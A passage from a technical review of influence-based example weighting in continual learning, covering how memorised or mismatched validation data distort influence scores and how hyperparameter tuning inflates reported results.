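With the most flips, the model was 5.6 points more accurate on the short-answer set than a model trained on the original labels, and 3.8 points less accurate on the long-answer set. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra flips also corrected length bias already present in the original data. Their scoring of the unflipped data gives this some support, since human annotators disagreed with the label on 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. But the annotators agreed with the label on 38 of those 100 pairs, and flipping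 such labels would add errors. The accuracy gain on the short-answer set doesn't show whether the flips corrected bias or led to overfitting, because the same pairs were used to choose the flips.

### When the model has trained on the validation examples

In continual learning, the buffer often provides both the replayed images and the old-task validation images. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the model's output for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. If p is 0.6, the size is 0.4. If the model has memorised the image and p is 0.999, the size is 0.001, or 400 times smaller. The validation gradient and every old-task score shrink too, even though the model may be forgetting old images that the buffer never stored.

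MetaSP's minimum-norm rule makes this failure hard to notice. Suppose memorisation shrinks the old-task scores of a, b and c to a hundredth of their size and the new-task scores stay the same. The rule gives more weight to the objective with the smaller scores, so γ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The fused scores of all three examples are then close to zero, and the weights differ from 1 by at most 0.0005, compared with 0.025 before. MetaSP in effect becomes plain replay but needs much more computation.

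GEM is not affected in quite the same way, because its test uses only the sign of a dot product. But the few stored images that the model has not memorised dominate the old-task gradient, so the test depends on fewer examples than the buffer contains.

In *Rehearsal Revealed* (2021), Eli Verwimp, Matthias De Lange and Tinne Tuytelaars found evidence on three benchmarks that models trained with replay tended to stay in a region of low loss for earlier tasks. However, the models risked overfitting the stored examples, which harmed their performance on other examples of those tasks. The experiments did not involve influence scores, so they do not show how this overfitting affects weighting.

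The closest evidence on the influence scores themselves comes from Ye and colleagues, who deliberately tuned a trained classifier on its validation set for 1,000 steps. The estimated influence of correctly labelled training images moved steadily towards zero. The standard influence score's AUC for finding mislabelled images fell from about 0.66 to 0.415, which is worse than guessing.

Ye and colleagues used this tuning because their score, gᵀ H⁻¹ g, does not need a validation gradient. Here g is the training example's gradient and H is now the Hessian of the validation loss. A model tuned on clean images tends to fit wrong labels badly, so mislabelled examples get large scores. This explains the AUC of 0.965, but the score is never negative, so it cannot show whether an example helps or harms. In continual learning, an unfamiliar but correct image from the new task might also get a large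 score. Balancing old and new tasks would need some other signal.

Memorising the training labels causes a related problem by shrinking g instead of v. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the standard score had an AUC of 0.790 with the model from epoch 60 but 0.658 with the model from epoch 100, which had fitted the wrong labels more closely.

MetaSP's schedule may reduce the problem by accident. After 45 epochs without the buffer, the model has probably forgotten much about the stored images, so their gradients are no longer close to zero when weighting begins. The model could memorise the images again in the last five epochs, but Sun and colleagues do not report how the old-task scores change during that time.

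### Validation data unlike what the model will meet

A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for a validation set drawn from the wrong data. Suppose the old tasks consist of two equally important groups of images, with gradients (2, −2) and (0, 1). Their average is (1, −0.5), the old-task gradient used above. If the validation set contains only the second group, c gets a score of +0.1 instead of −0.15. The example that helps the old tasks most then looks harmful, and adding more images from the second group does not change this.

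Min and colleagues tested two mismatches in their length experiment. For the first, they took validation pairs from HelpSteer2, which has more varied prompts, and answers from a newer model, and kept the 145 pairs in which the better answer was shorter. The AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620, about the same as the AUC of the score based on model confidence. The size of the validation set is unlikely to be the reason, because 50 pairs from the original source had been enough.

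In the second, they used the pairs in which the better answer was the longer one, and the AUC fell to 0.202. Reversing that ranking would give 0.798, almost the original result. The scores still separated the biased pairs from the rest about as well as before, but ranked them as the most helpful. A validation set that shares the fault in the training data is therefore worse than an uninformative one, since a program that follows it would strengthen the fault.

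*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect from a shifted validation set. LiLAW learns three numbers rather than a weight for each example. These numbers control how much weight easy, moderate and hard examples get, based on the model's probability for the given label and its highest probability for any label. After each training batch, LiLAW takes one step on the three numbers to lower the weighted loss on a batch of validation images.

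In the main test, Moturu and colleagues trained the last two layers of a pretrained image model on CIFAR-100, with half of the labels wrong. LiLAW raised accuracy by 1.35 points when the validation images came from the same source as the training images, and by 1.01 points when the validation images were altered by random flips, rotations and colour changes. Almost all of that difference comes from the baselines, because final accuracy with LiLAW was 76.55% in the first case and 76.53% in the second. Accuracy with LiLAW also varied by about 0.3 points between random seeds, so the experiment shows no clear effect of altering the validation images.

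The other tests of the validation set gave similar results. Varying its size from 5% to 30% of the training set gave gains of 0.90 to 1.62 points, with no trend. With 20% of the training labels wrong, making 90% of the validation labels wrong lowered the gain only from 0.67 to 0.59 points.

LiLAW's formulas suggest why it is robust. The weight for easy examples rises with the first number, and the loss is never negative, so lowering that number always lowers the weighted validation loss. The weight for hard examples falls as its number rises, so raising that number always lowers the loss. Apart from a very small decay term and the limits on the three numbers, every validation batch therefore pushes two of the three in a fixed direction, whatever its labels. The images affect only how fast those two move, so LiLAW's robustness is not evidence that influence scores would be equally robust.

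Mild image augmentation would also be a weak test of validation-set mismatch for influence-based methods. Flipping or recolouring images leaves the classes and their proportions unchanged. A pretrained model usually represents the original and altered images similarly, so the direction of the validation gradient barely changes. In continual learning, the likely mismatches are missing classes, wrong proportions between tasks and unanticipated kinds of request. A stronger test would remove some old classes from the validation set, or take them from another source, and measure accuracy on the material the set no longer covers.

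A validation set can also match the test set too closely. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write instructions that a second model follows to turn documents into question–answer pairs. The reward for each instruction depends on the influence score of the resulting pair, so the validation set shapes all the training data the system produces. For medicine, Fan and colleagues computed influence on the official test split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that is also one of their six medical evaluations.

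An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data scored 58.75% on MedQA, up from 51.45% before training and tied with the best competing dataset. The paper does not specify which MedQA questions the evaluation used. A check found almost no overlap between the validation and evaluation questions, which suggests that they were different. If they were the same, the reward would have depended on the test answers, and the MedQA score would not fairly estimate performance on new questions.

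The MedQA result is a favourable case because the validation and test questions, though different, come from the same benchmark. Results on the other five medical tests are better evidence of general benefit. Accuracy rose from 65.90% to 80.70% on questions about biomedical research papers and from 28.06% to 38.28% on graduate-level health questions. On the biology and medicine part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions, it rose only from 10.36% to 10.81%. On four of the six tests, at least one competing dataset did better.

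Fan and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of their synthetic data. The subsets with better average influence tended to produce more accurate models, and a fitted curve explained a little over half of the variation. Influence scores can therefore be a good guide when the validation data resemble the test data, but the HelpSteer2 result shows that they can be much less useful when the validation data come from somewhere else.

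### Remedies and their limits

The direct remedy for memorisation is to hold out some old examples and never train on them. This is easy for the new task, which might have 10,000 images, but for old tasks it takes images away from replay. On Split CIFAR-10, plain replay gained about six points when the buffer grew from 300 images to 500, so it might lose roughly three points if 100 of 300 images were set aside. That is a large part of the eight points that MetaSP gained over replay. Even then, 100 validation examples would give the wrong sign 5% of the time in the first calculation. Swapping the two groups partway through training would not help, because the model would already have trained on the new validation images.

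The weights can still fit held-out data, so the final result has to be measured on different examples, as the reversed trend on Min and colleagues' long-answer pairs shows.

Drawing fresh validation samples at each step prevents the same coincidences from adding up, provided that the pool is large. A company fine-tuning a language model may have such a pool (SEAL's safe dataset had 112,000 examples), but a buffer of 300 images is too small to supply many independent samples. Reducing the number of free weights helps whether the pool is large or small. A network that scores examples by their content, like the one in DataRater, can fit fewer coincidences.

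Another approach is to limit how often a lucky score can get the same example selected. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, point out that noisy scores can lead a program to select the same few examples repeatedly, which biases the average gradient. They subtract λ log(1 + u) from each score, where u is the number of times the example has already been selected. If scores range over one unit and λ is 0.5, an example selected seven times can no longer outrank one that has never been selected. Their scores use neither influence nor a validation set, but the penalty would work with any score. Its drawback is that it also penalises examples that really are the most useful.

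Using several validation sets can reveal conflicts that an average hides. In the two-group case, example c scores −0.4 on the first group and +0.1 on the second, b scores +0.2 and −0.1, and a scores −0.2 and 0. Only example a harms neither group. But each set requires another gradient calculation, and splitting a small buffer makes every score noisier. If eight old classes share 300 images, each class has about 37. An example that helps every class, with a true product of 0.5 for each, would appear to harm any one class about 15% of the time. If the errors are independent, it would appear to harm at least one of the eight about 74% of the time. A rule that rejected every example that appeared to harm any class would therefore reject most of the examples that help all of them.

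Worst-group objectives minimise the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain and colleagues apply a similar idea to choosing the validation set. They train an ordinary classifier, rank the examples by margin (the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class), and use those with the smallest margins for validation. Across their image datasets, the learned weights worked worst with easy validation examples, better with random ones and best with hard ones.

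They also proved that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, a version that learns the split during training solves

max over S of [ min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ; z), summed over the examples z in S ],

where S ranges over all subsets containing a fixed share of the data. The program therefore trains for the hardest share. With photographs that are naturally difficult to classify as the validation set, accuracy on ImageNet and on difficult test images rose by one to two points.

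In noisy data, though, the hardest examples are often mislabelled, a criticism Tong and colleagues make of greedy coresets. Jain and colleagues also note that a classifier trained for too long may have misleadingly large margins, and the same would be true of memorised buffer images. Sampling noise also affects which group looks worst. If eight groups had the same true loss, the highest measured loss would exceed the average by about 1.4 standard errors by chance, and with 37 images per group that could shift the training weights considerably. A worst-group rule also cannot protect a class or behaviour missing from every group.

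## How these methods are tuned and tested in continual learning

A weight cap, a worst-group rule or a penalty on uneven weights each adds a number that somebody has to choose. Such numbers are hyperparameters, the settings that ordinary training does not learn. An influence scheme has several:

- The step size of the trial update, which scales MetaSP's weight adjustments.
- The size of the validation samples.
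- The strength of any regulariser, such as the interference penalty that Sun, Mu and Hua use in replay selection.
- The point at which weighting starts (in MetaSP, five epochs before the end of each task).
- The buffer size and, if the developer holds out old examples, the share kept for validation.

Trying three values for each of the five settings would give 243 combinations. The usual method is to train a model with each combination and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. This optimises on validation data a second time, because the influence scores already fit the example weights to a validation set. If both steps use the same examples, the search favours settings that let the weights fit those examples closely, such as a long trial step, whether or not accuracy on new data improves. Choosing the settings on a separate set removes that problem, but the winning score still overestimates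 accuracy on new data.

### Why the best of many settings looks too good

Suppose a developer scores 100 settings on 1,000 validation examples, and every setting has a true accuracy of 50%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, and the highest score is highest only by chance. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives its average overestimate as the standard error times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, where N is the number of settings. For N = 100 that maximum is about 2.5, so if the errors are independent, the highest score overestimates the true accuracy by about 4 points on average.

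Real settings differ in quality, which reduces the overestimate. If true accuracies varied across the 100 settings with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same as the noise, the best score would be about 5.6 points above the average setting, and about half of that lead would be due to noise.

The errors in the scores are also not independent, because the developer scores every setting on the same examples. If the sample happens to contain many easy images, all 100 scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Luck can favour one setting over another only on examples where one model is right and the other is wrong. If two models are each right half the time and their errors are independent, they differ on 50% of the examples, and the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is √(0.5 / 1,000), or 2.2 points. If they differ on only 15%, it is 1.2 points.

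The table shows how far the best score is above the true accuracy on average, in percentage points, when every setting has a true accuracy of 50%. "85% agreement" means any two models are both right or both wrong on 85% of the examples.

| Settings compared | 1,000 examples, independent errors | 1,000 examples, 85% agreement | 10,000 examples, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
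| 30 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Agreement of 85% is realistic. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found an average of 85% among 66 ImageNet classifiers, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. They also trained 320 models with random settings on CIFAR-10, and those models agreed much more than chance would predict.

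Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the inflation in their own software, which searches for the best model for a table of data and had chosen models by their test scores. In a corrected run, they recorded both the best test score and the test score of the model with the best validation score. Across 58 classification datasets, the average gap between the two grew from 0.11 points with two candidates to 0.27 with 80. A formula that assumes independent errors had predicted 1.30. They attribute the difference mainly to the candidates being scored on the same test examples, though the formula also measures a slightly different quantity. In a related comparison, the inflation was zero on two thirds of the datasets and 3.25 points on one.

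Random variation between training runs can also inflate the best setting's score, even when all settings are evaluated on the same validation examples. If each setting's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across random seeds, the best of 100 equally good settings, each run once, would score on average 3.8 points above its mean accuracy across seeds, even on an unlimited validation set. Averaging five runs per setting would reduce this to 1.7 points. In continual learning, the order of the classes adds more variation.

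Scoring a new run of the winning candidate once on a separate test set gives an unbiased result. Without fresh data, the winner's score can be corrected statistically. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) builds a joint confidence region for all the candidates and takes the winner's interval from it. The correction is largest when there are many close competitors and almost disappears when the winner is far ahead.

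### The dispute over past-task validation data

In most continual-learning papers, researchers choose settings by end-of-training tuning. They train on the whole sequence of tasks with each setting, then keep the setting with the best final accuracy on validation examples from every task. A deployed learner could not be tuned this way because it sees the sequence only once.

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, objected that such settings depend on data from all tasks, which breaks the rule that a learner visits each task once and in order. They rejected the suggestion that validation data should be exempt from the rule. Their example was a method that, after each task, adjusted a correction for bias to perform best on the validation sets of every task so far, which they considered an unfair advantage. They recommended that continual-learning methods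 avoid influential hyperparameters altogether.

Their own experiments did not follow the stricter rule. They searched over settings using the test sets, to give the competitors of their preferred method the best possible chance. Because this search already broke the rule, they saw little value in separate validation sets. They ran each setting once, then repeated the chosen one 20 times. The repeats removed the luck of a single run, but they used the same test images that were used to choose the setting.

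Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old tasks by penalising changes to the parameters they depend on. Earlier papers had reported that it failed on a task-incremental benchmark of handwritten digits. In their search, van de Ven and Tolias found that EWC reached 98.64% accuracy with penalties several orders of magnitude larger than usual, against 87.19% with no protection.

A learner needs some validation data from past tasks to measure its own forgetting, and a company that fine-tunes a model in stages can often keep a small set of old questions. The disagreement over keeping this data is largely about how to count it. Validation examples take up storage and carry information about old tasks, so a method with 200 replay images and 100 validation images should be compared with one that replays all 300. This matters even more for influence weighting, where validation examples affect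 every update instead of setting one number per task. MetaSP's old-task validation samples already count towards its storage because they come from the buffer.

Some recent work tunes without using later tasks. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) tunes on roughly the first fifth of the tasks. A time-series benchmark described in *Combining Statistical Features and Deep Encodings for Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Time Series Classification* (2026) sets aside three tasks for tuning, so the final model never learns their classes. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses only the current task. It starts with a penalty on parameter changes so strong that the model learns nothing new, then weakens it until accuracy on the new task reaches a fixed share of the best achievable. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start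 Continual Learning* (2026) still follows the older practice of tuning on data from all tasks. It tunes each algorithm separately on every dataset and split, using 20% of the data from every class.

### Five tuning procedures compared

Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, tested how much accuracy a learner loses by tuning realistically. They compared end-of-training tuning with four alternatives:

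- First-task tuning tries every setting on the first task and keeps the winner for all later tasks.
- Current-task tuning chooses new settings for each task, using held-out examples from that task.
- Stored-validation tuning also chooses new settings for each task, but adds the held-out examples of earlier tasks, which the model never trains on.
- Buffer tuning uses a sample of the replay buffer to represent the earlier tasks. The model does not train on this sample while it tries out settings for the current task, but it has trained on the same examples before.

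They applied all five procedures to five replay methods with a buffer of 5,120 images. They searched over the learning rate and, for two methods, one or two other coefficients, which gave 10 to 90 combinations per method. The benchmarks were Split CIFAR-10, Split CIFAR-100, two other image collections, and two sequences of 20 tasks of unequal size.

Lee and colleagues concluded that all five tuning methods performed similarly and that none was consistently best. First-task tuning scored on average less than one point below end-of-training tuning and needs far less computation. With 90 settings and ten tasks, it trains on about 100 tasks in total, while end-of-training tuning trains on about 900. Default settings usually did worse than tuned ones, and sometimes far worse. For example, iCaRL reached 5.30% on Tiny ImageNet with defaults and 36.42% with first-task tuning.

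In their class-incremental results, one procedure has a larger gap. The table gives the average difference from end-of-training tuning across the 30 combinations of method and benchmark.

| Procedure | Average difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Current task | −0.3 |
| First task | −0.7 |
| Stored validation sets | −1.0 |
| Replay buffer | −3.3 |

Buffer tuning did worse than end-of-training tuning in 24 of the 30 cases. One very unstable result adds a good deal to the average shortfall, which is still 2.7 points without it. The paper's CORe50 figures for iCaRL are identical to its CIFAR-100 figures, presumably through a copying error, but leaving them out barely changes the average. A likely cause of the shortfall is memorisation of the buffer images, which also weakens MetaSP's old-task scores. Accuracy on memorised images understates forgetting, so the search picks settings that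 protect old tasks too little.

Tuning on the first task alone is the least demanding procedure, but Lee and colleagues warn that it fails if the first task is a poor guide to later ones, although this did not happen on their benchmarks. It cannot work for MetaSP, which begins weighting examples only with the second task. The first task therefore provides no information about how to set the trial step, the validation samples or the starting point, so the search needs at least two tasks.

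Tuning early looks less promising in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) tuned two standard algorithms on only a small percentage of the agent's lifetime data. The agents generally performed poorly, though several techniques for preserving a network's ability to learn worked surprisingly well.

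### Settings carried over to new data

In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) asked whether published rankings of methods hold when researchers tune on one dataset and test on another. In the first phase, they tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and averaged the results of each combination over five class orders. They kept the combination with the best balance of final accuracy and average accuracy, which is the mean of the scores after each task. In the second phase, they trained with those settings on different classes, keeping the number of tasks and classes per task the same.

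They ran more than 8,000 experiments on 15 class-incremental methods. They also list many papers whose researchers tuned directly on test data, including the papers that introduced at least seven of these methods.

The table shows results for ten tasks of ten classes each. The tuning data were 100 ImageNet classes and the new data were 100 others. WA, BiC and PODNet are older methods. FOSTER and MEMO are newer, and their papers reported slightly better results than DER. This DER adds a new network for each task and is unrelated to the replay method of the same name.

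| Method | Average accuracy, tuning data (%) | Average accuracy, new data (%) | Final accuracy, new data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 59.85 | 61.49 | 44.27 |
| BiC | 67.31 | 71.81 | 58.77 |
| WA | 69.54 | 72.93 | 59.89 |
| PODNet | 68.74 | 71.76 | 57.48 |
| DER | 72.93 | 77.12 | 70.23 |
| FOSTER | 71.99 | 68.41 | 61.46 |
| MEMO | 71.25 | 71.35 | 61.94 |

On the tuning data, FOSTER and MEMO came close to DER and beat the three older methods on average accuracy. On the new data, FOSTER fell behind all three older methods, while MEMO fell behind two and was within half a point of the third, PODNet. DER stayed well ahead. Another method, BEEF, has no result here because it produced invalid numbers during training for some class orders, but it matched DER in a six-task version of the test.

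Cha and Cho conclude that most leading methods failed to reproduce their reported performance, but their tables support a narrower claim about rankings. Most methods scored higher on the new set of classes, though scores on two different sets are not directly comparable. FOSTER and MEMO still beat the three older methods on final accuracy, and the differences in average accuracy between MEMO and the older methods are smaller than the variation between class orders. The clearest failure is that neither FOSTER nor MEMO kept its reported lead over DER.

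Methods that start from a pretrained model can also do poorly with settings tuned on a different dataset. EASE, one of the newest, reached 77.07% final accuracy on a bird-photograph benchmark, against 78.27% for the older RanPAC, when both used their published settings. When both were tuned on the birds and tested on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, EASE reached 61.96% and RanPAC 79.59%. With settings tuned on ImageNet-R, RanPAC's final accuracy on a set of difficult photographs averaged 38.53% over 20 tasks, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

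Every method got 30 random combinations of settings, but plain replay had seven settings to tune and FOSTER had thirteen, so the search covered FOSTER's options more thinly. A poor search is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the chosen settings beat FOSTER's published ones by two points of average accuracy on the tuning data.

### How both findings can hold

Lee and colleagues changed the method for choosing hyperparameters but still tuned on data from the same sequence of tasks. The tasks in a split benchmark are similar, so a learning rate that suits the first tends to suit the rest. Cha and Cho used a harder test, applying the chosen hyperparameters to other classes and sometimes to another kind of image.

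The two papers also measured different things. First-task tuning can lose less than one point on average across methods and still change which one ranks best. In Lee and colleagues' own class-incremental results on the CORe50 benchmark, the replay method DER++ beat another, ESMER, by 51.87% to 45.08% with end-of-training tuning, but ESMER led by 47.07% to 46.07% with first-task tuning.

Some methods are much more sensitive to the tuning data than others. In one comparison, Cha and Cho tested methods on the same 50 CIFAR classes, in six tasks, after tuning them on either other CIFAR classes or ImageNet classes. Tuning on ImageNet instead of CIFAR lowered final accuracy from 62.62% to 61.33% for PODNet, from 67.98% to 64.76% for DER, from 64.64% to 50.58% for MEMO, and from 58.22% to 39.65% for BiC. Newer methods were not always the most sensitive, as BiC is one of the older ones, and PODNet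 lost little accuracy despite having many settings.

Neither paper tested influence-based weighting. MetaSP has more settings to tune than plain replay, and its validation signal resembles the one that did worst in Lee and colleagues' comparison. It may therefore be sensitive to tuning, but it could equally turn out as stable as PODNet. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) warns that, for replay methods in general, tuning the buffer's settings on the same sequence that produces the final score can leak information about future tasks into the choice of what to store.

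### A test for influence-based weighting

The missing experiment would apply the two-phase protocol to MetaSP and the simplest competing methods. Researchers would tune every method on half of CIFAR-100's classes, then use the same settings on the other half and on a set of ImageNet classes. A second version would tune on only the first two tasks of the test sequence, as a deployed learner could.

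The choice of baselines matters as much as the protocol. Plain replay should have an adjustable multiplier on the replay loss and the option of replaying only in the last few epochs, since these two changes might explain part of MetaSP's gain. Another baseline should use the same schedule with random example weights. If MetaSP beats plain replay but not these modified versions, the influence scores are not responsible for the gain. A further version of MetaSP could hold out some old images for validation and count them in its storage.

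Every method should get the same total computation for its search. Zhang and Zhao's software had selected models by test score and used about twice its time limit, while its competitors stayed closer to theirs. When they corrected both faults, the share of datasets it won fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Test-set selection accounted for 4.8 points of the drop, and they attribute most of the rest to computing time. A full MetaSP run on Split CIFAR-10 takes about 2.2 times as long as plain replay, so replay should get about twice as many trial runs. At Sun and colleagues' speed, testing 30 combinations of settings with five class orders each would take MetaSP about ten days if run one after another.

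The final comparison should test every method on the same new class orders, so that easy or difficult orders affect all methods alike. A gain of eight points would be obvious after a few runs. If the true gain were 1.5 points and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16 class orders would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

Researchers should also commit to the analysis before they see any test result. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026), for example, fixed the data splits, the settings to try, the number of repetitions and the statistical analysis in advance, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the whole plan. Its software loads test data only if the fingerprint matches, and it logs every access.
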